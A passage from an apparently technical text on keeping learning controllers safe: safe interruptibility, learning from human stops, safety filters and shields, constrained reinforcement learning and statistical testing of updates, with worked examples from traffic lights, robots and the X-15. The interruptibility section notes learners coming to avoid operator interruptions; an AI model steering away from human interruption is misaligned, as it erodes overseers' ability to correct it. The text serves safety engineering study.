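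$$\begin{aligned} \text{Sarsa:}\quad & r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{executed}}) \\ \text{Q-learning:}\quad & r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \end{aligned}$$

Sarsa uses the action the robot actually carried out next, even if the person imposed it. If we ignore the discount, its estimate for heading to the door is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Q-learning uses the best action available at the door, which is worth 10, so the robot keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under their conditions. They also showed that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses the action the robot's own policy would have chosen.

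Deployed systems break several of those conditions. The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states and a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A neural network estimates values for states the learner has never visited, and an error in one estimate can spread to others. The proof also requires some runs without the interruption, but operators won't let a robot hit a wall even occasionally to keep the estimates unbiased.

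The most important condition for learning under rescue is that an interruption changes only the robot's action. If the supervisor steers the robot with a joystick, the log can record her command as an action, and a critic can learn that the robot's own command would have failed. If she walks into the yard and lifts the robot clear, the log records that the robot drove on and ended up safe. Q-learning then credits the rescue to driving on, as Sarsa does. Q-OIL's separate critics do not help, because they keep a bonus from spreading, whereas the false success is part of the task's own reward.

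Safe interruptibility also conflicts with learning from stops. RLIF uses every stop as a signal to change the policy, whereas a safely interruptible learner does not learn from stops. Either approach can be right, depending on why the operator stopped the robot. Learning from the stop makes sense if the robot made a mistake, but not if it was stopped only because a visitor walked in. A second button for "stop, and don't do that again" would let the operator distinguish these cases, if there is time to choose.

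Once a learner begins to avoid interruptions, operators take over less often, but the learner also does less useful work. The operator might see the warehouse robot sorting boxes on dry days, or a traffic light settling into a conservative fixed cycle that nobody bothers to override.

### Exploration on a live system

To improve, a learner has to try actions other than the ones it currently prefers, and on a live system each trial affects somebody. If 1% of choices were random, a traffic light that decides every ten seconds would pick a random phase about 3.6 times an hour, and an insulin controller that decides every five minutes would give about three random doses a day. Many algorithms also reward varied actions, including the one Zhou and colleagues used after their warm start.

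Choosing a cautious policy doesn't solve the problem. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* compared two kinds of offline policy, both of which rely on a learned model of the environment. The optimistic policy pursues the highest return that the model predicts. The pessimistic one stays where the model's predictions are most certain. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on each of four datasets, the average scores were:

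| Offline policy | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 57.2 | 68.2 |
| Pessimistic | 86.2 | 33.8 |

The ranking reversed on all four datasets when conditions changed, though on one of them the two were nearly equal afterward. Caution helped the policy while conditions stayed the same but hindered it once they changed. The controllers that most need fine-tuning may therefore also need the riskiest exploration.

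A supervisor makes exploration safer but less informative. If she overrides every odd action, the learner gets no data on what those actions would have led to, and may record the trials as errors. Exploration looks like a fault from the control desk, except that the controller acts strangely once and then behaves normally in the same situation. A console light that marks deliberate trials would let her decide whether to allow one, and would keep her from reporting it as a defect.

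### When the operator adapts too

People adapt to a controller while it is adapting to them. Suppose an operator wants a green light to last 40 seconds and the policy gives 30. Each evening, an update moves the policy halfway towards what she asked for, so asking for 40 produces 35. She learns to exaggerate and asks for 50, which produces 40. Separately, the engineers see that her corrections are reliable and make the policy adopt them in full. She is still asking for 50, so the light now stays green for 50 seconds, 10 more than she wants.

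Together, the two adjustments produce a light that never settles. She asks for 50 and gets 50. The next day she asks for 30, to bring it down to 40, and gets 30. If she exaggerates the gap by a factor k and the update adopts a share m of her request, then each day:

$$\text{new error} = (1 - km) \times \text{old error}$$

The error disappears when k = 2 and m = ½, or when k = 1 and m = 1. When k = 2 and m = 1, the error changes sign every day without shrinking, and increasing either value makes it grow. The symptoms are corrections that alternate in direction and complaints from the operator that the controller overreacts.

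Drivers adapt as well. If the side street gets green lights sooner, more drivers will use it, the queue there will grow, and the controller will give it more green time. Experiments with a programmed expert and unchanging traffic, like Li and colleagues', cannot show either effect. Brief sessions with human supervisors are also unlikely to show them, since people take time to learn how a controller behaves.

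### One update, a thousand junctions

A policy shared across sites can learn from all of their data, but a bad update affects them all at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions, and each monthly update has a 1% chance of being bad. If every junction trains its own policy and the failures are independent, about ten junctions fail in a typical month. If all the junctions share one policy, all 1,000 fail together in an average of one month out of 100, and none fail in the other months.

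The average number of failures is the same, but supervisors are less able to cope when the failures happen together. If the control room can run 30 junctions by hand, it can almost always handle separate failures, but a bad shared update would leave 970 junctions without help. The long quiet periods also encourage managers to cut operators, because the 30 they are paying for seem to have nothing to do.

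A faulty version shared by every junction is also hard to diagnose, because all the new data come from it and no junction still runs the old version for comparison. The fault shows up as the same complaint from unconnected places within hours of a release. An operator watching only a few junctions may blame local traffic, so someone has to compare reports across the whole fleet.

### The precedent in adaptive flight control

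Engineers saw some of these failures long before offline reinforcement learning, in aircraft whose controllers adjusted themselves in flight. The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. In the thin air there, its control surfaces had little effect, so the controller needed a high gain, meaning a strong response to each error. In thicker air, the same gain would make the aircraft oscillate. The third X-15 carried Honeywell's MH-96 system, which raised its gain until it detected a slight oscillation, then lowered the gain.

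On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the aircraft's controls and increased pilot Michael Adams's workload. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin into a steep dive. The adaptive system then began to oscillate in pitch and failed to lower its gain as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up, killing Adams. NASA's inquiry blamed distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo as well as the adaptive system.

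Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky re-examined the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). They noted that the MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability, and simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and with a later adaptive design that had such a proof. The later design kept control in a simulated failure that caused the reconstructed MH-96 to lose it.

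A proof covers only the system that it describes, however, as Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in the 1980s with what engineers now call the Rohrs counterexample. They took an adaptive controller that was provably stable for a simple machine with one slow response. They then added a faster response that the designers' model had left out, as any real machine would have. The simple model is stable at any feedback gain k. For the fuller one, stability depends on the polynomial:

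$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + (229 + 458k)$$

A standard test requires the last term to be less than 31 × 259 = 8,029, so the machine becomes unstable once k exceeds about 17. The correct gain for the task was 1, which seems to leave plenty of room. But the controller changed its gain at a rate proportional to the tracking error e times the measured output y. Suppose the output is on target at y₀ apart from a small ripple d, so that the error is just d:

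$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \eta\, e\, y = \eta\,(d\,y_0 + d^2)$$

The constant η sets the speed of adaptation. The first term averages to zero, but d² is never negative, so the ripple steadily raises the gain while the machine appears to work perfectly. With η = 1 and an average d² of 0.01, a ripple of constant size would raise the gain from 1 to 17 in about 27 minutes, after which the output would oscillate out of control.

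The same drift can occur at a traffic light. An operator who overrides only when she sees a queue will lengthen green phases and rarely shorten them. If each override moves the policy a little and nothing pulls it back, cycles will get longer month after month, even though each correction looks reasonable. The early sign is a steady change in the controller's actions while traffic stays the same, before delays change. The X-15 also shows that a controller well adjusted for one set of conditions can be dangerous minutes later in another.

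The comparison is weaker on timing, because the MH-96 changed its gain within seconds, with the pilot on board, whereas a policy that changes overnight leaves time for tests. The mathematics hardly applies. Rohrs and colleagues could calculate the limit of 17 because their machine had a short, known equation and their controller had two adjustable gains. Nobody can make that calculation for a neural network with millions of parameters in city traffic, so its engineers won't know how close an update has brought it to such a limit.

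## Limiting what the controller and its updates can do

Engineers can limit an update even when they cannot calculate how far it may safely go. A limit on actions checks each command before the machine carries it out, so it applies whatever the policy has learned. A limit on updates restricts how the policy changes in training, but it cannot block a dangerous command that the policy has already learned to give. A traffic light can have both a circuit that prevents two crossing roads from getting a green light at once and a rule that each evening's update may change the policy's choices only slightly.

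### The safety filter

A safety filter is a component between the policy and the machine. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a monitor calculates a safety margin for the current state and the proposed action. If the margin is large enough, the filter lets the action through unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the action.

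The margin has to look beyond the next moment. A car that is 20 m from a wall and travelling at 20 m/s has not hit anything, but with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s² it needs 40 m to stop. A filter that checked only the next tenth of a second would let it carry on. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids harm indefinitely. They describe it with a function h that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be the gap that would remain after an emergency stop:

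$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and b is the strongest braking available. This h is a control barrier function if the controller can always satisfy the following condition on how fast it falls:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\rho\, h$$

The margin can shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its current size, so it cannot shrink at all once it reaches zero. A car that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there. Smaller values of the constant ρ make the filter intervene earlier.

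The gap closes at speed v, so an acceleration of a changes h at the rate −v − va/b. Putting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration that the filter allows:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\rho h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With ρ = 1, a car moving at 10 m/s with a 20 m gap has h = 10 and may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, a 15 m gap gives h = 5, and the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. A 10 m gap gives h = 0, and the car must brake fully.

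Most filters make the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write this as a search for the nearest safe action:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a'} \tfrac12 \lVert a' - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that } a' \text{ is safe in the current state}$$

If the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² with the 15 m gap, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. If the policy already proposes braking at 4 m/s², the filter does nothing.

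A formula for h is hard to find when the machine is complicated. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses a predictive filter instead. At each step, the filter simulates the machine a short time ahead and looks for a sequence of commands that brings it to a region where a known controller can keep it safe. If the policy's command can't begin such a sequence, the filter uses the closest command that can. This takes more computing while the machine runs but less preparation.

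### A car, a wall and 20 metres

The highest safe speed for a 20 m gap follows from setting h to zero. With braking of 5 m/s², it is √(2 × 5 × 20) = 14.1 m/s, or 51 km/h. This assumes that the brakes act at once and work perfectly. With a delay of τ seconds, the car also travels vτ metres before it slows, so the condition becomes:

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad v \le -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + 2bd}$$

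| Assumptions | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| Immediate braking at 5 m/s² | 14.1 m/s |
| Half a second of delay | 11.9 m/s |
| The same delay, and braking of only 4 m/s² | 10.8 m/s |
| The same, and a sensor that reads 20 m when the gap is 18 m | 10.2 m/s |

Small errors have serious effects. Suppose the filter allows 14.1 m/s, but the brakes have the half-second delay and slow the car by only 4 m/s². The car covers 7.1 m before it starts to slow and hits the wall at 9.8 m/s, about 35 km/h. Designing for all the errors in the table prevents the crash but makes the car 28% slower, even when nothing is wrong.

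### Shields and backup controllers

A traffic light chooses among a few phases, so its designers can list and check every possible state. They can use this list to build a filter called a shield. They first mark every state that breaks a rule. Then they mark every state from which all actions lead to a marked one, and repeat this step until they find no more. The shield forbids any action that could lead to a marked state.

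Suppose a side street must never wait more than 120 seconds, the controller chooses a phase every 10 seconds, and a pedestrian phase lasts 30 seconds and cannot be cut short. If the pedestrian phase starts when the side street has waited 100 seconds, the street will wait 130. The shield therefore allows the pedestrian phase at 90 seconds but forbids it once the wait reaches 100, even though no rule has been broken yet. The policy can then choose the phase with the highest estimated return from those the shield allows.

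The number of states grows quickly with the number of lanes. Ten lanes with 20 possible queue lengths each give 20¹⁰ combinations, about ten trillion, so designers usually leave most of the traffic out of the model. A shield that tracks only signals and waiting times can prevent conflicting greens but cannot detect a queue blocking the next junction.

Another option is to hand control to a simpler program. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system while a monitor checks whether a simple, verified backup could still recover from the current state. The monitor must switch to the backup if the complex controller's commands could make recovery impossible before the next check.

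For the car, the backup could be full braking in a straight line. If the monitor checks every half-second and the learned policy could accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, a car at 10 m/s could travel 5.4 m, reach 11.5 m/s and then need 13.2 m to stop. The total is 18.6 m, so the policy can keep control with a 20 m gap. At 10.5 m/s the total is just over 20 m, and the backup has to take over. This limit is well below 14.1 m/s, the speed from which the car could stop within 20 m by braking immediately, because the calculation assumes the policy may accelerate for the full half-second first. For traffic signals, a city could use a fixed timetable of phases as the backup, since engineers can check it fully in advance.

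### What the guarantees need

All of these guarantees depend on a correct model, adequate sensing and a safe action that is always available, though the exact requirements differ from one guarantee to another.

| Method | Model | Sensing | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | How commands change the motion, including delays | The quantities in h, such as gap and speed | Brakes or motors strong enough to meet the condition |
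| Predictive filter | Motion over the whole look-ahead, and the largest possible error in it | The full state of the machine | A final region that a known controller can hold |
| Shield | Every state that can follow each action | Which listed state the system is in | At least one permitted action in every reachable state |
| Simplex | The worst the learned policy can do between checks | Whether the backup could still recover | A backup verified for the current conditions |

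A safety filter can fail because of errors in its model or its sensing. If the model assumes a dry road, the filter will underestimate a car's stopping distance on a wet one. If a robot's camera misses a glass door, the filter uses the distance to the wall behind it and allows the robot to drive into the glass. The policy often uses the same camera, so both can fail together. Giving the filter a separate sensor helps more than improving a filter that still relies on that camera.

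There may also be no safe action available. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that barrier functions do not guarantee that the required commands are within the machine's limits, so the condition could require braking at 9 m/s² from a car that can only brake at 5 m/s². Stopping isn't always safe either. A drone cannot safely stop its motors in the air, and an insulin pump that stops for many hours lets blood glucose rise dangerously.

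*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence of safety. It describes filters and shields as rigorous under modelled dynamics, but finds weak formal support for long tasks in which robots handle objects. For example, when a robot pushes a plug into a socket, the moment of contact is hard to model, and that is also when the robot is most likely to break something.

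### Filters learned from failures and stops

When nobody can write down a model of the system, a safety filter can be learned from data. *FAITH* (2026) trains one for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. In a walking task, the filter kept the robot safe in 99.95% of cases, or all but one in 2,000, and retained 97% of the return the robot had without a filter. When no action meets the learned safety condition, the filter tries to choose the one with the least predicted harm. After a strong push, for example, the robot let itself fall away from the area where a person would be standing. This protection depends on the accuracy of the learned predictions.

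*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned filter during offline-to-online training. A model predicts whether the policy's action will lead to a failure within the next few steps. If the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy acts instead. The model and the recovery policy stay frozen while the main policy learns, so an update cannot weaken them. This design resembles Simplex, except that the recovery policy is unverified.

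The filter reduced failures by an average of 43.6% in simulation and 73.1% on a real robot arm, compared with the same learning algorithm without it. Each simulated task still averaged between 879 and 3,393 failed episodes over a million training steps. The filter also had to learn from failures, so for each real task, people spent 10 to 20 minutes steering the robot into the kinds of failure they expected. Causing failures deliberately is possible when the robot is working with a toy football, but not when it is working with a patient.

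The paper also reports that the policy's performance on the real robot improved by 11.3% over its own starting point. The unfiltered method improved by 15.0% by the same calculation, from a slightly lower start on each task, so the experiment supports a gain in safety but not faster learning.

A person's decisions about when to stop a robot can also define where a filter should act. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, show a person recordings or simulations of a policy and ask her to stop any run that becomes unsafe. The system stores the state at each stop and gives a warning when a new state is close to a stored one. On a small drone, the warning triggers a backup mode that steers towards previously safe states.

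A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the distance at which a state is too close to a stored failure. In simplified form, the system calculates the distance from each stored failure to its nearest neighbour and ranks these distances. If future failures come from the same source, the next failure's distance is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking. With 25 stored failures, a threshold at the 24th distance catches the next failure with a probability of at least 24/26, or about 92%. Catching 99% requires at least 99 stored failures, because with fewer the system can meet that guarantee only by flagging the whole state space.

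The guarantee covers only failures of the policy the labeller watched while labelling. Fine-tuning changes the policy and can produce failures unlike the stored ones, so the team needs new labels after each substantial update. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, and the filter reflects the labeller's judgment of what is dangerous, including anything she missed.

### What the learner sees behind a filter

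A filter that overrides the policy's actions can mislead the learner. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating towards the wall at 3 m/s², and the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. If the log pairs the proposed action with the result, the critic learns that accelerating towards the wall ends safely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the executed action for this reason.

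*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both actions and trains the critic on the executed one. It also passes the policy's next action through the filter before calculating the critic's target:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \text{filter}(\pi(s'))\big)$$

(The full version also rewards varied actions.) Without this step, the target would include the value of an action the filter would never allow.

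Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that some algorithms need a record of the proposed actions because they can learn only from their current policy's own choices. The learner then treats the filter as part of the environment, and its critic estimates what happens after a proposal when the filter is on. These estimates are consistent while the filter stays the same, but if someone loosens it or reuses the log to train a controller without it, the critic's high value for accelerating towards the wall is wrong. The log should therefore contain the proposed action, the executed action and the version of the filter.

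Training behind a filter has another difficulty, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. With the 15 m gap, proposals to brake at 2, to hold speed and to accelerate at 3 all become braking at 2.5. They lead to the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer the proposal that was nearly right. A common remedy subtracts a penalty for the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$$

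With w = 1, the penalty is 0.25 for proposing to brake at 2 and 30.25 for proposing to accelerate at 3, so the policy learns to make safer proposals. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more damage when designers build the filter into the policy network than when they treat it as part of the environment. With suitable penalties, either arrangement could perform well.

A controller trained without the filter may also behave badly once engineers add one. It can repeatedly output commands that would break the limit, and the filter's corrections then make the machine jerk. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' tests, a small drone followed its path poorly when the filter was added only after training, and flew more smoothly when its controller was trained with the filter. However, a controller trained this way may come to depend on the filter.

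*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter's corrections can push a robot off the paths in its demonstrations, into situations it has few examples of. Braking along the planned path avoids this but cannot take the robot around an obstacle, so the paper trains on demonstrations that complete the task by different routes. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) instead fine-tunes a finished policy to work with a filter already in use, by giving the policy information about the filter's current limits.

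A filter may also alter the human supervisor's commands. *Safety with Agency* (2025), for example, presents a filter for assisted motor racing that changes a human driver's actions as little as possible. If a learner copies overrides, the log needs both the supervisor's original command and the filtered one. The disagreement count should compare her original command with the action the policy proposed. If the policy proposes accelerating and both the filter and the supervisor brake, comparing her command with the executed action would wrongly show agreement between her and the policy.

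### Cost constraints and their price

Constrained reinforcement learning puts safety into the training objective. Each harmful event adds to a cost, and the policy has to maximise its expected return J_R while keeping its expected cost J_C below a limit κ. The usual method turns this into a single objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on cost:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - \kappa\big) \qquad\qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - \kappa)\big)$$

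The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The constant η sets how fast.

Suppose a delivery robot gets a return of 10 and has four near misses a day if it passes close to pedestrians, or gets a return of 7 and has none if it keeps its distance. The limit is one near miss a day, the penalty weight λ starts at zero, and its step size η is 0.1. Passing close scores 10 − 3λ and keeping away scores 7 + λ, so the robot passes close as long as λ is below 0.75. Each day of passing close raises λ by 0.3, so the robot does this for three days and causes 12 near misses, when the limit allows three.

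The robot then keeps its distance, and λ falls by 0.1 a day until the reward for passing close again exceeds the penalty. From the sixth day, the robot passes close on one day in four and has four near misses on each of those days. This averages exactly one near miss a day, which satisfies the constraint. The method finds the right value of λ by exceeding the limit, and even then it controls only the average number of near misses.

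Training on recorded data before release avoids the early violations but requires estimating the violations a policy would cause. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such methods use these estimates to adjust the multiplier, and that they fix the limit during training. A hospital that wanted a stricter limit would have to retrain the policy.

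Someone also has to define the cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns it from human preferences in recorded data, then collects a smaller number of new labels while the policy trains, to allow for distribution shift. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) train the policy directly on two kinds of human feedback, without a separate cost model. People compare pairs of recordings by how well the task went and mark each recording as safe or unsafe. Omitting the cost model avoids errors that would build up in a learned cost over many steps, but leaves no explicit cost for an engineer to inspect.

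### FOSP

Cao and colleagues designed FOSP to reduce violations while a policy adapts to new surroundings. It keeps the offline policy frozen next to a new one and learns a model of the environment that predicts images, rewards and costs. It also estimates u(s), the probability that the policy will break a safety constraint at some point after state s. Training mainly rewards actions that improve the return when u is low and actions that reduce the cost when u is high.

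FOSP chooses randomly between the actions the two policies propose, favoring the one with the higher score. An action's score is its estimated return minus its estimated cost, each scaled by its largest possible value. With scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and a randomness setting of 0.1, FOSP picks the higher-scoring action 73% of the time. It makes unsafe actions less likely but doesn't veto them as a filter would, and a high return can outweigh a high cost.

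Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five simulated tasks in which a robot uses camera images to reach goals without touching hazards. The averages below are recalculated from their results for each task because some of the printed averages are slightly wrong.

| Method | Return | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| FOSP before fine-tuning | 11.1 | 7.62 |
| FOSP after fine-tuning | 16.2 | 0.54 |
| SafeDreamer, fine-tuned | 12.5 | 1.01 |
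| Recovery RL, fine-tuned | 6.9 | 0.91 |
| DreamerV3, fine-tuned, no safety constraint | 20.8 | 169.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, trained online | 7.5 | 27.6 |

FOSP had the lowest cost and the highest return of the methods with a safety constraint in this table. The comparison may be unfair to PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier like the one above. The test protocol that Cao and colleagues followed normally limits cost to 25 per episode. If they kept that limit, PPO-Lagrangian came close to doing what it was designed to do.

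Results on a real robot arm were much less reassuring. The arm had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles that were not in its training data. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Collisions before | Collisions during fine-tuning | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

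The arm hit something in 32 of 60 attempts before fine-tuning, 25 of 60 during it, and 14 of 60 after it. The drop from 32 to 14 is too large to be explained by chance variation between attempts. But the arm still hit something in almost a quarter of attempts afterwards, so an arm that moves near people would also need a filter.

Cao and colleagues' standard dataset contained equal shares of safe, unsafe and random behaviour. When they used mostly safe recordings instead, the policy became aggressive and often broke the constraints, because its model had too few examples of violations to learn to predict them. A well-run junction or hospital produces mostly safe records, so a team there may have to create unsafe examples in simulation.

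### Staying close to a reference policy

A penalty or limit on distance from a reference policy keeps an update near behaviour that engineers have already tested. RIFT uses the reference policy to fill in what stops leave out, but the same penalty can also act as a safety device. The usual limit is on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the states the controller visits:

$$\sum_s d(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_0(s)\big] \le \epsilon$$

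Here d(s) is the share of time spent in state s, and ε is the largest average change allowed. A rare state therefore adds little to this average, even if the controller's behaviour there changes a lot.

Suppose an ambulance is approaching at one decision in 1,000. The reference policy gives it a green light 99% of the time, but the updated policy does so only 1% of the time. The divergence in that state is large, at 0.98 × ln 99 = 4.5. If nothing else has changed, the average over all decisions is only 0.0045, so the update stays within an average limit of 0.01. Raising the probability of one of two ordinary phases from 50% to 55% at every decision would produce a larger average, 0.0050, though hardly anyone would notice the change.

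The training program may not detect the change, because it estimates the average change from samples, and a batch of 256 random decisions contains no ambulance 77% of the time. A limit on the largest change in any state would block the update, but nobody can check every state. A team can instead keep a list of rare, important states and limit the change in each one.

The reference policy also has to be safe to imitate. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a common formulation that limits the expected cost and the divergence from the policy that produced the recorded data. That data contains safe and unsafe behaviour, so a controller that stays close to it can reproduce both.

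*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) takes a policy that already earns high returns and makes it safer without new interaction. It raises the probability of actions in safe recordings, relative to the reference policy, and lowers it for actions in unsafe ones. A further term keeps the policy imitating the safe recordings, and performance collapsed when this term was removed. The paper reports 60–92% fewer constraint violations and catastrophic failures in simulation, with returns largely intact. The preferences came from sorting recordings by a known cost, so the results don't show how the method performs when people disagree.

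A tight limit also slows useful learning. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) reports that limits on policy updates stabilize early fine-tuning but hinder it later, and that removing them all at once lowers performance. Loosening the limit in stages is a compromise, if the team tests the policy at each stage.

### Small corrections to a frozen policy

Freezing a policy and learning only a small correction to its actions limits how much those actions can change in every state, including rare ones. If the correction can change a vehicle's sideways speed by at most 0.1 m/s, no update can exceed that at any single step. But small changes can add up over many steps. Ten seconds of full correction in the same direction moves the vehicle a metre sideways, which may put it in the next lane. The frozen policy may steer back, but the limit doesn't guarantee that it will.

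Liu and colleagues give some evidence that restricting a controller to small corrections to a frozen policy may do little alone. In an hour of training to insert plugs, their robot triggered two emergency stops with a person guiding it and 15 without, though both versions had this restriction. The stops came from automatic limits on joint positions and contact force, which caught what the small corrections had allowed. This was one task, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

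### Hazards that nobody specified

A hand-written filter covers only the hazards that someone has described. For example, a shield that blocks conflicting green lights will still show green to a lane where a cyclist has fallen. Feldman and colleagues similarly note that constraints written by users can miss unusual cases. Learned filters also cover situations that resemble past failures or stops, but a new kind of failure may resemble none of them.

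The supervisor can cover hazards that a filter misses if they develop slowly and in plain view. She can see the cyclist and turn the light red without anybody having written a rule about cyclists. Liu and colleagues' plug experiment also suggests that a person can steer a robot away from trouble before the automatic limits act. Supervision is much less reliable against fast hazards. Drivers in studies needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take over. A car at 10 m/s travels 27 m in that time, and the wall was 20 m away.

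Designers must also decide whether the supervisor can override the filter. An override lets her mistakes through, but without one the filter may block the only sensible action in a situation they never imagined, such as driving over a solid line to escape a fire. One workable arrangement gives the filter priority over her ordinary commands and gives her a separate, logged control that switches it off.

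After a takeover, the team can add a rule for the hazard it revealed. But each rule forbids some actions, and enough rules together can leave the controller with no permitted action, so the team has to check them as a set.

Broad limits help with hazards that no specific rule covers. If the car's speed never exceeds 6 m/s, a supervisor with the average takeover time can stop it within 20 m, whatever the obstacle is. With a slower supervisor, the car would still hit an obstacle at that distance, and the average comes from drivers who mostly had a warning. A team that relies on people to catch unspecified hazards should therefore set the speed limit by how long its own supervisors take to notice a hazard without a warning.

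## Testing, releasing and withdrawing updated versions

A speed limit based on the supervisors' reaction times stays in force through every update. Test results from before an update are harder to apply to the new policy, because they describe the old policy's behaviour.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a version completes n independent episodes without a failure. If it fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

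$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues give upper bounds on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Showing that a version fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure, or 125 days of continuous operation if each episode is an hour at a junction. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 episodes. Lower standards require far fewer episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies this calculation to policies trained by reinforcement learning and requires about 45 failure-free episodes to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

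This evidence never accumulates for a policy that changes after every episode, because each version runs for only one episode. One clean episode gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. A version that runs a junction for a month can have at most 720 clean hours, which lowers the bound to 0.42%.

A hundred junctions running the same version would log 3,000 hours in little more than a day. But those hours would share the same weather and any public holiday, so they would provide less evidence than 3,000 independent episodes. Gao and colleagues give a similar warning about robot trials that share a setup or an operator. The team should also count an episode as a failure if a supervisor had to rescue it.

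A clean record across many versions does support a weaker claim. Suppose n versions run one episode each, version i fails with probability p_i, and the average of these probabilities is p̄. The chance that none of them fails is:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \;\le\; (1-\bar p)^n$$

3,000 clean episodes, one from each version, are good evidence that the versions' average failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. Some versions could still be much worse than average. Thirty versions that each fail 5% of the time add only 0.05 percentage points to the average, and there is a 21% chance that none of them would fail in its single episode. Applying the average to tonight's update also assumes that training will keep producing policies similar to the past versions, which is doubtful if the traffic or the operators have changed.

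### Evidence that survives an update

If the safety filter is unchanged, some of its earlier test results still apply after a policy update, because it treats every policy's proposals alike. Those tests measure how reliably the filter catches dangerous proposals, but harm also depends on how often the policy makes them. If the filter misses one dangerous proposal in 100, a policy that makes one such proposal every 1,000 episodes causes harm about once in 100,000 episodes. If an update raises that rate to one every 10 episodes, harm occurs about once in 1,000. The second estimate assumes that the new policy's dangerous proposals resemble those used to test the filter.

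Tests of a filter also have to check that the machine still does its job. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, put a filter between simulated robot arms and their learned skills. It removed 98–100% of safety violations on five of six tasks by discarding the policy's entire action on most steps, but the robots completed none of the tasks. The filter got a near-perfect score even though it stopped the robots, because the acceptance criterion counted only violations.

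Limits on the size of an update carry evidence in a different way. Suppose an episode has T decisions, and the new version's choice differs from the old one's with average probability ε in the states that the old version visits. Until their first difference, the two versions produce the same episode, so the new failure rate can exceed the old one by at most the chance that they ever differ:

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + T\varepsilon$$

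With 360 decisions in an hour, ε must be below about three in a million to keep the added risk below 1 in 1,000. A team could check this by running the candidate on 3,000 recorded hours and confirming that it never chooses differently from the current version. The team could reuse the records for later candidates, as long as nobody trains on them or uses them to pick candidates. But there would be little reason to release an update that passes this test, since it would have changed no decisions in 3,000 hours.

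The bound is more useful when the changes affect only one situation. If the new version differs only while a tram is waiting, the evidence about hours without trams still holds, and the team can focus its tests on trams.

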